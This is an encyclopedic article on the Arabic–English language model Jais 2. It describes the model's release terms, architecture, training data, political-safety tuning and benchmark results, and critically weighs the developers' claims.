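# Jais 2: the Arabic language model released by Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras in 2025

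## What Jais 2 is and the terms on which it was released

Jais 2 is a pair of large language models for Arabic and English, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Three organisations released it on 9 December 2025: Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42; the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi; and Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines, and the developers also offer the larger one as a chatbot.

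MBZUAI (2025) announced Jais 2 as "the world's leading open-weight Arabic Large Language Model", built "from the ground up" on an Arabic-first dataset. In Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025), Preslav Nakov, who heads the university's department of natural language processing, spoke of "building sovereign Arabic models". Together, these sources describe the model as leading, open-weight, sovereign, and both Arabic-centric and trained from scratch. These are four separate claims, and a model could easily meet one without meeting another. Whether Jais 2 is open-weight depends on what people can download and under which licence, but answering that requires some background on the developers, on Arabic and on the earlier Jais models.

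### The partners

Inception is the part of G42 that built its AI models. G42 had merged it into another subsidiary, Core42, and then brought it back in 2024, as Middle East AI News reported in *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models*. In June 2026 it became Inception42. Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes a shift from research institute to "sovereign agentic AI deployer", a company that installs AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for government bodies and large firms. By July it had a partnership with Microsoft to spread such agents through the UAE's government and businesses, according to Zaman (2026), in *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*. The 8B model's download page is now under Inception42, but some of the sample code on it still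 points to the old Inception address.

MBZUAI opened in 2020 as a university devoted to AI, according to Combs in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. Its Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory founded in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, did the university's share of the work on Jais 2. AAP's *MBZUAI Launches Institute of Foundation Models and Establishes Silicon Valley AI Lab* reports that the institute took on Jais when it was founded, along with K2, the university's other model line.

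Cerebras has the clearest role of the three partners. It makes unusually large chips, each cut from a whole silicon wafer, and Natalia Vassilieva, a Cerebras vice president, said in the announcement that Jais 2 "was both trained and is now served on Cerebras systems" ("served" meaning run for users). Cerebras staff also did research, since Vassilieva co-wrote the developers' technical report. It is harder to tell how Inception and MBZUAI divided the rest of the work. Inception hosts the downloads, but the technical report credits a single "Jais Team" drawn from all three partners.

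### Language models, and why Arabic is hard for them

A language model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer runs a huge body of text through the formula and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction fine-tuning then trains the base model on pairs of requests and good answers to turn it into a chat model.

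The parameter count is the usual measure of size, and it is looser than it looks. Hugging Face, the website where Inception publishes its models, lists the "70B" model at 72 billion. The technical report, Anwar, Freihat, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Jais 2* (2026), gives the dimensions that explain the gap. The model's 68 layers hold about 69.9 billion parameters, and two tables that convert the 150,272 entries of its vocabulary into numbers and back hold another 2.2 billion. (The report first came out in December 2025; the August 2026 version is the more cautiously worded one.)

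Arabic is a hard case for this method. Educated speakers write Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal language of news, law and schooling, but at home they speak a dialect, and the dialects differ from MSA and from each other in words, sounds and grammar. In a sample chat in the technical report, "How are you?", said to a man, is *kayfa ḥāluka* in MSA, *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlōnak* in the Gulf and *kīf dāyir* in Morocco. All four change when said to a woman; *izzayak*, for example, becomes *izzayik*. Online, many people type their dialect in Latin letters and digits, called Arabizi, in which 7 stands for ḥ. They also switch into English or French mid-sentence. Pretraining on newspapers and official documents would expose a model to very little of this.

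There is also far less Arabic text than English. The statistical systems of the early 2000s already ran short of data and generalised poorly across dialects, according to a history of the field in *Arab World Regional Special Section*, in *Communications of the ACM*. The training text for the first Jais model contained 72 billion Arabic tokens and 279 billion tokens of English and code, according to its download page, Inception42's *Jais-13b*, and the developers made 1.6 passes through the Arabic part. For Jais 2 they gathered more than 600 billion Arabic tokens.

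### From the first Jais to Jais 3

That first model, with 13 billion parameters, dates from August 2023. MBZUAI's *Meet "Jais", The World's Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* described it as "homegrown" in Abu Dhabi and meant for more than 400 million Arabic speakers. A 30-billion-parameter model followed. Inception trained both from scratch rather than starting from another developer's model.

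In 2024 Inception released 20 models at once, in eight sizes from 590 million to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, Jais 70B, it switched from training from scratch to adapting Llama 2, an English-centred model from the American company Meta. According to Inception's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models*, the team continued Llama 2's training on 370 billion tokens, 330 billion of them Arabic, and doubled its vocabulary so that it "splits Arabic words less aggressively", which reduces the computing needed per sentence. Neha Sengupta, a scientist at Inception, said the team chose this method because the computing and environmental impact of training from scratch were "significant" at 70 billion parameters and above.

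A 70-billion-parameter Jais model already existed before December 2025, but Jais 2 was the first of that size to be trained from scratch, which Inception had judged too expensive about a year earlier. Anwar and colleagues call it, to their knowledge, the largest open Arabic-centric model trained from scratch, although a few pages later they describe it only as "among the largest".

Jais 2 was the newest Jais model for ten months. In October 2026, MBZUAI and Inception42 launched Jais 3, a set of six open language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, plus a speech recognition model, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). Speech is the clearest addition. According to Arafa's *Talking your language* (2026), the new system can transcribe MSA and the dialects of 19 Arab countries, even when speakers switch into English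 or French. It can also identify the dialect and add the vowel marks that Arabic writing usually leaves out.

The more interesting change is that the developers built Jais 3 on K2 Horizon, a family of general-purpose models that MBZUAI had released a month earlier. This was a return to adapting an existing model, as in 2024, but the base model now came from Abu Dhabi instead of Meta. Adaptation seems to have helped. Bayoumi (2026), in *«جيس 3».. ذكاء اصطناعي إماراتي يفهم اللهجات والسياق الثقافي*, reports that one of the models rose from 56.4 to 79.6 on one test after the developers adapted it to Arabic. This result covers only one model and one of the 24 benchmarks they used, so it is weak evidence that a good Arabic model doesn't have to be trained from scratch.

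Unlike Jais 2, Jais 3 does not seem to have been co-developed by Cerebras. Emarat Al Youm and Arafa both name the university and Inception42 as its makers. MBZUAI (2026), the announcement of K2 Horizon, mentions Cerebras only as one of several companies that run the K2 Horizon models for customers, along with Compass, Amazon's AWS and Nebius. It does not specify whose chips trained those models.

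### How open the release is

A model is open-weight if people can download its trained parameters, called weights, whether or not the developers publish the training data and code. This is a lower standard than "open source" for ordinary software, which requires that others be able to see how the software was made.

Both sizes of Jais 2 are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to their download pages (Inception's *Jais-2* for the 70B model and Inception42's *Jais-2-8B-Chat* for the smaller one). The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material, including commercially, and covers the contributors' relevant patents. Anyone who redistributes the material must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. A bank could, for example, fine-tune Jais 2 on its own documents and sell the result without asking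 or paying Inception. The download pages also list "inappropriate" uses, including hate speech, disinformation, and medical or legal decisions without human oversight. Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit these uses, so the list appears to be advice rather than a condition of the licence.

To download the 70B model, users had to log in to Hugging Face and agree to share contact information. The 8B page shows no such request. Some people will mind losing their anonymity, but the requirement hardly counts against calling the model open-weight, because the licence allows anyone who downloads it to post a copy elsewhere without the same condition.

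Hardware requirements are likely to keep more people from using Jais 2 than the login requirement. Inception publishes the 70B model in a format that uses two bytes per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 144 gigabytes, and the sample server command splits the model across two processors. The 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes and runs on one processor. An earlier copy of the 70B model's Hugging Face page listed no hosting companies offering it, so users could not rent access through the site at that time.

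Inception appears to have released only the chat versions of Jais 2. Middle East AI News' *Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI release Jais 2 Arabic LLM* names two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters from some point in its training), Jais-2-8B-Chat and Jais-2-70B-Chat, and the download pages describe the same two. Neither source mentions base models, which Inception published alongside the chat versions of the earlier 13B, 30B and 2024 70B models. The omission matters mostly to researchers who want to study what pretraining alone produced and to companies that want to make their own decisions about a chatbot's tone, refusals and safety. Both need a base model, because a chat model has already been trained to follow its developers' decisions. Anwar and colleagues write of "full openness of weights", which is an overstatement if the two chat checkpoints are the whole release.

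The release also leaves out the training data and the training code. The developers list the weights and a chat app among their contributions, but not the Arabic corpus or the programs that cleaned it and trained the models on it. The code needed to run Jais 2 is public in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used software libraries. Without the training data and code, the "reproducibility" that Anwar and colleagues say the release supports is limited. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on the same weights and see whether they get the same score, but they cannot retrain the model or check which texts went into it. Claims about the size and quality of the Arabic data therefore rest on the developers' description.

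MBZUAI released much more with K2 Horizon in September 2026, publishing the training data, code and methodology along with the weights. Outsiders with enough computing power could in principle rebuild the K2 Horizon models, but they can only use, probe and modify the finished Jais 2.

### The chat app

Most users will never download the model's weights but can use it through Jais Chat. Inception announced the iPhone version of Jais Chat in May 2024, when only earlier Jais models were available (*G42 launches JAIS Chat*, 2024). Jais 2 was available on the chat website the day it was released, while Middle East AI News listed the iPhone and Android apps as "coming soon". By August 2026, Anwar and colleagues described the 70B model as running on the website and both apps.

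The app's stated speed is up to 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. Jais 2 can handle at most 8,192 tokens at a time, including both question and answer, so at full speed the app would reach that limit in about four seconds, far faster than anyone reads. The figure is for the hosted service, and the downloaded weights can be expected to run much more slowly on ordinary processors.

The app may no longer run Jais 2. The August description predates Jais 3, and the developers could have switched the app to a newer model since.

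## How Jais 2 was trained, and how far its training is Arabic

Descriptions of Jais 2 often call it both "trained from scratch" and "Arabic-centric", but these are separate claims. Training a model from scratch means pretraining it from random parameter values. A developer can instead adapt another company's finished model by continuing its pretraining, as Inception did with Llama 2 for some of its 2024 models. The *Jais Family Model Card*, the download notes for that year's models, lists the adapted models as "jais-adapted" and those trained from scratch as "jais-family". An adapted model still reflects the original developer's choices about data, which the new developer may not know about.

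Jais 2 was trained from scratch in this sense. The technical report, *Jais 2*, describes the random starting values, and the model's layers have a different shape from Llama's, so Llama's parameters would not have fitted. The claim covers only the parameters, though. Other companies' models generated or evaluated some of the text used in later stages of training.

The developers seem to use "Arabic-centric", a looser term, to mean that good Arabic was their main goal and that they chose the vocabulary, data and fine-tuning with that goal in mind. It can't mean that most of the training text was Arabic, since only 28% was.

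### Vocabulary and size

Jais 2 reads and writes text using a list of 150,272 tokens, which its developers fixed before training. They built the list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (an Arabic letter takes two) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Words that are common in the sample become single tokens, and rare words stay in pieces. In a mostly English sample, few Arabic pairs would be frequent enough to join. The sample for Jais 2 was 31.25% Arabic, 20.83% English and 20.83% French, and the rest was four other languages and program code.

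The Arabic word *wa-sa-yaktubūnahā*, "and they will write it", has ten letters in Arabic script. A vocabulary with little Arabic in it might split the word into ten tokens, and a good Arabic one into perhaps three, though these counts are only illustrative. Each token requires a pass through the whole model, at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 144 billion operations for the larger Jais 2. Using three tokens instead of ten would cut that computation by 70% and let more text fit within the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. Anwar and colleagues write that the vocabulary makes training and use "highly efficient", but they don't measure the saving in their section on it.

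The larger model's dimensions show where its 72 billion parameters are. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers (the hidden size) and passes them through 68 layers, each with two parts:

- Attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, uses four tables of 7,168 × 7,168 parameters, or 206 million.
- The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, expands the 7,168 numbers to 57,344 (the filter size) and shrinks them back. This takes two tables of 7,168 × 57,344 parameters, or 822 million.

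That makes 1.03 billion parameters per layer and 69.9 billion across all 68 layers. The two vocabulary tables add 2 × 150,272 × 7,168, or 2.2 billion, for a total of 72 billion, which matches the figure on Hugging Face. The match is a good check on the calculation, because the total would be about 100 billion if the model had three feed-forward tables per layer instead of two, as Llama and many other recent models do.

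About 80% of each layer is therefore feed-forward. The eightfold expansion is more than twice Llama 3's. The developers link it to their activation function, squared ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones. For any given token, many of the 57,344 intermediate values are zero, and the developers argue that this makes wide layers worthwhile.

The developers searched for good training settings on a model of 100 million parameters, because training the 70B model several times would have been far too expensive. The small model had the same number of layers, 68, but a hidden size of only 256. They then used scaling rules called maximal update parameterization to carry settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) over to the 70B model, which is 28 times as wide. They trained the 70B model on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with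 2,048 in the first stage of the original Jais.

### The pretraining text

The developers collected 624 billion Arabic tokens. If that is 28% of the total, the rest of the mix works out as follows.

| Type of text | Share | Tokens (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 28% | 624 |
| General web text, in English | 40% | 890 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 450 |
| Program code | 10% | 220 |
| Synthetic (written by language models) | 2% | 45 |

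The total is about 2.2 trillion tokens. The developers' design experiments, described in the technical report, used 31 training tokens per parameter, which gives the same total for 72 billion parameters. Cerebras's launch post, likewise titled *Jais 2* (2025), gives 2.6 trillion. The company may have included later stages of training, but it doesn't explain the difference.

In its launch announcement, MBZUAI called the training data the "richest Arabic-first dataset to date". Outsiders can't check "richest" because the data is unpublished, but "Arabic-first" is hard to reconcile with Arabic's share of the data. Arabic already made up about 29% of the original Jais's training text, counting repeated passes through the Arabic portion. Jais 2 was trained on far more Arabic, but Arabic's share of the total hardly changed.

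The developers arrived at 28% through experiments on small models. After 56 studies they had two leading candidates, one with 20% Arabic and one with 8%, which they compared again at 6.7 billion parameters. The December 2025 version of *Jais 2* reports that the 20% mix scored 43.83 on Arabic tests and the 8% mix 43.28, a gain of about half a point from two and a half times as much Arabic. One likely reason for the small gain is that these were Arabic versions of English tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge, much of which a model can learn from English text. The tests would barely measure improvements in handling Egyptian dialect or poetry, so they probably understate the benefit of Arabic text.

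The developers then raised the Arabic share from 20% to 28% so that they could use all 624 billion Arabic tokens. At 20%, a run of 2.2 trillion tokens would have used only about 450 billion of them. The developers tested higher ratios of Arabic to English before settling on 28%, and cut synthetic text from 10% to 2% to make room. This account comes from the August 2026 version of the report. The December version gives the 20% mix as the final one, which doesn't fit its own figure of 624 billion Arabic tokens, so the August account is more believable.

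The developers chose the English text partly for its effect on Arabic. They trained small models on three public web collections and picked the collection they judged best for Arabic, although they rated another best for English. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the model trained on the chosen collection scored 41.39 on the Arabic tests, compared with 40.80 for the model trained on the collection rated best for English.

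It is less clear where all the Arabic came from. Anwar and colleagues describe two sources: the data used for the first Jais, cleaned again under looser rules, and smaller hand-picked collections of dialect, poetry, literature, religious texts and science. The old rules excluded documents with even a little noise, such as stray web code. The new ones exclude a document only if most of it is noise, and clean the rest. The developers put their curated, highest-quality subset at 26 billion tokens, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that covers all the hand-picked collections or only the religious one. Either way, nearly 600 billion tokens would have to come from the older data, and looser rules alone seem unlikely to have expanded the first model's 72 billion tokens that much. Inception's 2024 adaptation of Llama 2 had already used 330 billion Arabic tokens, so the developers may have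 started from a later, larger version of the Jais data.

### How much computing it took

A standard estimate of training cost is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on making a prediction and about four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For the 70B model this gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.5 × 10²³ operations.

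Meta says it trained Llama 3.3 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that comes to at least 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, between six and seven times as many as for Jais 2. Cerebras writes that Jais 2 used "about one-seventh" of the data used for Llama 3 70B, which is right if Jais 2 was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. With Cerebras's own figure of 2.6 trillion, it would be closer to one-sixth.

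The estimate supports the developers' claim of a much smaller training budget. The saving applies only to training, because the two models are about the same size and need a similar amount of computation to generate each token. The estimate excludes the 8B model, the small-model experiments and the later stages of training.

### How much dialect

At launch, MBZUAI promised "greater fluency across Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and regional dialects". The curated dialect text covers 17 varieties, with Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi and Emirati Arabic the largest. It totals only about 600 million tokens, roughly 0.1% of the Arabic data, or one token in 3,700 of the whole pretraining mix. The training data probably contains more dialect than this, since ordinary web text includes forums and comments in dialect, but the developers give no estimate.

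Instruction fine-tuning covered Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic much more fully than other dialects. The developers built 458,000 general instruction examples in Moroccan and 1.85 million in Egyptian, covering many kinds of requests. Both sets include Arabizi, and both rely partly on translated English instructions. Training in the other dialects consisted mainly of narrower tasks, such as translating sentences and identifying the dialect of a text.

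The developers' tables list about 160,000 examples for identifying Gulf Arabic, the dialect group of Abu Dhabi, but only about 9,300 Gulf sentence pairs for translation, compared with about 49,000 for Egyptian and about 78,000 for Moroccan. A model trained this way should be good at recognising Gulf Arabic, but it was trained much less on writing it.

The dialects covered can't be listed exactly, because the technical report uses two language codes for Yemeni dialects in one table and for Iraqi and Libyan Arabic in another. The second reading matches the international standard for these codes, so the fine-tuning tables may contain no Yemeni Arabic.

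### The final phase of pretraining

In a step called annealing, the developers changed the data mix for the last 10% of pretraining to emphasise high-quality text and weak subjects. They first tested four new mixes on a model of 2.7 billion parameters and compared them with continuing the old mix.

| Mix for the final phase | Arabic score | English score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (28% Arabic, 20% mathematics) | 42.52 | 47.50 | 3.36 |
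| 40% Arabic, 15% mathematics | 42.74 | 47.63 | 2.12 |
| 80% Arabic, 5% mathematics | 43.00 | 46.99 | 2.43 |
| 5% Arabic, 80% mathematics | 41.35 | 46.64 | 3.34 |
| 20% Arabic, 40% mathematics (chosen) | 42.66 | 47.71 | 2.35 |

With the chosen data mix, the average score rose by 0.14 points in Arabic and 0.21 in English but fell by about one point in mathematics, even though the mix doubled the share of mathematical text. These results, from a table by Anwar and colleagues, do not match the improvements of "5–9%" they report in the average Arabic, English and mathematics scores. The larger gains may come from other model sizes, for which they give no results.

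The mathematics scores are nearly useless because a model this small solves only about 3% of the problems, and even a mix of 80% mathematics did no better than the old one. The mix with 80% Arabic got the best Arabic score, but the developers chose one with less Arabic than the old mix. The 80% Arabic mix would have lowered the English score by half a point. Rejecting it was reasonable for a bilingual model, but it meant the developers did not put Arabic first at this step.

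### From base model to chatbot

The developers then pretrained the model further, making two passes over a new collection. Half of the collection repeated text from the original mix so that the model would not lose what it had learned. The new material included the curated Arabic texts, synthetic textbooks, and multiple-choice questions with explanations.

Instruction fine-tuning followed, with three passes over more than 20 million pairs of requests and answers. Some were rewritten from the first Jais, some came from public collections, and language models wrote or translated many of the others. Here the developers' interest in Arab culture is easiest to see:

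- **Poetry:** from 427,337 poems, the developers made exercises in which the model identifies a poem's poet, era, genre or metre, or writes a new poem to order.
- **Islamic questions:** there are 150,890 examples, each ending with a disclaimer about the limits of an AI's answer on religious matters.
- **Dream interpretation:** the developers gathered 5,568 symbols and their meanings from classical authorities such as Ibn Sīrīn.
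- **Cuisine:** templates turn recipes into questions about ingredients and method.

Few general-purpose models get training like this, although it makes up a small part of the 20 million pairs. The developers also found that adding more examples eventually stopped improving the model's ability to follow complicated instructions.

Their next step was direct preference optimization (DPO), using about 200,000 pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. DPO starts from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. For each answer, the "gain" is the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become than it was under the frozen copy. Training then reduces

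loss = −log σ(0.1 × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Comparing with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from what it already does, and the factor of 0.1 sets how strongly.

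Accounts differ on who decided which answers were better. Cerebras describes "human preference comparisons". According to the technical report, the developers started with public collections of preference data, which may well contain human judgments, and expanded them using two models. Jais 2 answered new prompts, and a leading language model, which the developers do not name, criticised each answer and supplied a preferred one. Some of what Jais 2 learned about good answers therefore came from another model.

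Cerebras also describes a final stage of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method in which a model generates several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The introduction to the technical report lists GRPO too, but according to a footnote, the developers only experimented with it and did not use it for the released models. The footnote is probably correct, since it is more specific.

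### Safety training and political topics

Part of the instruction data was about safety. The developers combined public collections of offensive Arabic into 136,393 examples, each with an explanation of why a sentence is or isn't offensive. According to the December 2025 version of *Jais 2*, Google's Gemini wrote the explanations. The August version refers only to an "annotation model".

A second set deals with dangerous and politically sensitive questions. It builds on a 2025 benchmark by Yasser Ashraf, Preslav Nakov of the Jais team, and others. The benchmark divides risks into five general types, such as misinformation and malicious use, and eight regional ones, including governance, political dynamics, repression, and human rights and freedom of expression. The Jais developers split the eight regional types into 25, making 30 types in all, and had a language model generate about 50,000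 general and 66,000 regional pairs of questions and answers. The questions were meant to be challenging or accusatory and the answers safe.

Separate instructions for each type determined what counted as safe. Anwar and colleagues print two sets as examples. On territorial disputes, answers should avoid political bias and "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". On social inequality, they should mention government programmes where relevant, but also "validate marginalized perspectives if supported by data". If the model cannot follow the instructions, it must refuse. These two sets lean towards official positions but allow criticism. The developers do not print the instructions for repression or for civil and political rights, where such a leaning would matter most.

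The developers also wrote a safety prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In the English version, they tell the model to refuse help with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, to protect privacy, and to avoid defaming any person, group, city or country. Only the Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural topics, with brief, general answers that avoid details and name no parties or points of view. If a service used both prompts as written, someone asking about politics in Arabic could get a vaguer answer than someone asking in English.

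To measure the effect, the developers ran Ashraf and colleagues' benchmark of about 5,800 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the answers. It judged the regional questions from both a governmental and an oppositional perspective. Under the original scoring, an answer to a regional question counted as safe only if the model refused. The developers found that this marked many harmless answers as unsafe, so they also accepted unbiased, "politically correct" answers. That change seems fair, but other criteria are harder to defend as measures of safety. One, for regional disputes, is whether the answer will "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims".

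| Answers from the 70B model judged safe | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 82.80% | 88.00% |
| Regional, governmental perspective | 88.66% | 99.13% |
| Regional, oppositional perspective | 93.34% | 99.77% |

Without the prompt, Inception's 2024 adaptation of Llama 2 did better than Jais 2 on both regional measures, at 90.47% and 97.71%. So the new training data alone did not make Jais 2 safer than its predecessor by this standard.

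The prompt did far more to remove answers that broke the political criteria than to stop the model from giving out harmful information. In the December version, the developers count 469 unsafe answers to general questions and 351 to regional ones from the governmental perspective, including 118 about repression. The percentages in the table imply that the prompt cut the general failures by about 30%, to about 330, and the regional ones by over 90%, to fewer than 30.

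The sample answers in the technical report contain more than the Arabic prompt would allow. When asked whether Gulf states control their media and use them for propaganda, the 70B model first gives the governments' view that regulation ensures professionalism, then describes press-freedom organisations' concerns about state or near-state control of much of the media. An answer that strictly followed the rule in the Arabic prompt would have to omit both.

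## Whether the benchmarks make Jais 2 the leading Arabic model

The "leading" Arabic model can mean at least three things: the best of the models built mainly for Arabic, the best open model of its size at Arabic tasks, or the best at Arabic of any model, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are not public. A model could easily be the best in the first sense and still be far from the best in the third.

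MBZUAI's launch announcement claimed that Jais 2 led open-weight models. The December 2025 version of the technical report, *Jais 2*, called the models "the most capable and culturally aligned Arabic LLMs to date", without limiting the comparison to open models. By August 2026 the developers had narrowed this claim to "leading results among the evaluated open models" on two tests, OALL2 and AraGen, and downgraded their description of the 8B model from "best-in-class" to "competitive". The December introduction already said that Jais 2 led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, but the report had no section of leaderboard results until the developers added one in August.

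For the 70B model, the August wording is about right. The 8B model's results are more mixed.

### The two general tests

OALL2 is the second Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. The developers ran six of its seven tasks with the leaderboard's own software and averaged the scores. The table, from the August version of *Jais 2*, compares the 70B model with Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

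| OALL2 task (% correct) | Jais 2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa: reading and classification | 84.47 | 80.22 | 78.02 |
| EXAMS: school examinations | 63.87 | 67.23 | 59.03 |
| ArabicMMLU: knowledge, written in Arabic | 80.27 | 69.65 | 71.39 |
| MMLU-HT: knowledge, translated from English | 68.22 | 67.82 | 72.11 |
| AraTrust: truthfulness and safety | 91.44 | 87.76 | 88.15 |
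| MadinahQA: Arabic language and grammar | 87.90 | 72.71 | 58.49 |
| **Average** | **79.36** | **74.23** | **71.20** |

Jais 2's advantage is in Arabic and the Arab world rather than in general knowledge. More than four fifths of its lead over Llama 3.3 comes from two tasks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. On tests of general knowledge translated from English, it is level with Llama and behind Qwen. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of Arabic but much less text overall than competing models.

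The 8B model scored 72.40, ahead of Hala-9B, another Arabic-centred model, at 70.02. This lead depends almost entirely on MadinahQA, which tests grammar. Without it, the averages would be 70.1 for Jais 2, 69.9 for Hala and 69.8 for the Saudi model ALLaM-7B, which is effectively a tie.

AraGen tests written answers to 279 questions on reasoning, general knowledge, grammar and safety, some of them in several turns. Another language model grades each answer against a reference written or checked by experts. The final score averages six grades, for correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Jais 2 70B scored 70.71, compared with 62.58 for Qwen2.5 72B and 61.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. Jais 2 8B scored 58.64, five and a half points above the next-best model in its class.

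On correctness alone, the 70B model's score is equivalent to about 225 right answers, against about 201 for Qwen. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 24 questions, but on a test this small the true margin could be much narrower or wider. The larger class included only two rivals. The organisers of AraGen keep the current questions private so that nobody can train on them, but the developers used a set from December 2024 that was already public. They could therefore have trained on those questions, although nothing suggests that they did.

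These results are good evidence that Jais 2 70B was the best large open model built for Arabic when it came out, but there were very few such models. Apart from earlier Jais models, the only other large model in the OALL2 table that could count as Arabic-centric is Falcon-H1 34B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which scored 72.96. The 2024 Jais adaptation of Llama 2 scored 63.53, so Jais 2 was a large improvement over the previous generation.

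### Dialects

The developers tested whether models can recognise dialects by showing them a sentence and five possible labels, so guessing would score 20%. Over about 56,000 sentences from two collections, MADAR and QADI, the 70B Jais 2 model averaged 59.78%, followed by the 2024 Jais 70B at 50.61%. Jais 2 correctly identified 87% to 96% of Egyptian sentences and, in MADAR, Moroccan ones. It scored 6.67%, far worse than guessing, on a dialect that the developers label Yemeni in this test but that is probably Iraqi. The 8B Jais 2 model averaged 44.24%, behind ALLaM-7B at 48.11%.

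A model can identify a dialect without understanding what the speaker means. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues) tests understanding more directly, using 3,000 general-knowledge questions translated by hand into each of five dialects, including Emirati. Qwen2.5 72B scores highest at 71.61%, followed by Falcon-H1 34B at 69.54% and Jais 2 70B at 67.32%. Freihat and Nakov, who co-wrote the paper, are also on the Jais team.

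Qwen's 4.3-point lead probably reflects broader knowledge rather than better handling of dialect, because it leads by a similar 3.9 points on MMLU-HT, a similar set of questions in MSA. Both models seem to lose little when the questions switch to dialect. The result still counts against Jais 2, because a user asking a question in Egyptian Arabic wants the right answer. It also means that a model with no particular focus on Arabic can cope with dialect about as well as Jais 2 does.

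The developers write that Jais 2 70B is the strongest open model in all four of their translation tables, but their own figures put Llama 3.1 70B ahead on FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages and dialects. Llama scores higher both when translating into dialects (25.20 against 19.68) and when translating out of them (40.49 against 39.78).

These figures are BLEU scores, which measure how much of a translation's wording also appears in a human reference translation:

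BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. The factor b penalises translations shorter than the reference.

BLEU works badly when the source and target languages are nearly the same. Suppose an MSA sentence has ten words and the reference translation into a Saudi dialect changes only the fifth. A model that copied the MSA sentence would match 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, for a score of about 66. A model that wrote natural dialect but chose different words from the reference translator could score much lower.

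Something like this seems to have happened with Najdi, a Saudi dialect. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.39 on translation from MSA into Najdi, Jais 2 70B scored 31.65, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.16. Inception's 2024 adaptation of Llama 2, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 60.51. It is unlikely to write Najdi five times as well as Gemini, and copying would explain the scores much better.

Averaging the FLORES results separately for each source or target language makes the pattern clearer.

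| FLORES translation (average BLEU) | Jais 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| From MSA into eight dialects and English | 23.6 | 35.6 |
| From English into eight dialects and MSA | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| From eight dialects into MSA | 40.2 | 43.6 |
| From eight dialects into English | 39.4 | 37.3 |

Llama's lead comes from the rows where copying is possible. Copying helps little when translating dialect into English, because the model has to understand the dialect, and Jais 2 beats Llama on all eight dialects in that direction. So the developers' statement is wrong about their own tables, but Jais 2 70B may well be the better dialect translator of the two. Its advantage is small when translating from English, where a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model from the Canadian company Cohere does slightly better still, averaging 16.5.

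Jais 2 did poorly on MADAR's translation test. The 70B model averaged about 13 BLEU, below the 14.2 of Yehia-7B, an open Arabic model a tenth of its size. From Saudi dialect into English, Jais 2 scored 18.31 against 40.84 for Llama 3.3, although the two are close on the same task in FLORES. The gap on MADAR could therefore reflect how the model formatted its answers as much as its grasp of the dialect.

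### Poetry, religion and food

The developers put most of their special effort into Arab culture, and Jais 2 did well in several of its subjects. The largest lead is in dream interpretation, where the 70B model scored 85.39% and ALLaM-7B, the best open model outside the Jais 2 family, scored 62.89%. The developers had fine-tuned Jais 2 on dream symbols from classical authors, so this result mostly confirms that the training worked. In poetry, the 70B model averaged 69.02% over 14 tasks, such as naming a poem's metre or era, against 61.48% for Qwen2.5 72B. It did especially well at identifying a poem's author, scoring 79.75% against Qwen's 60.65%.

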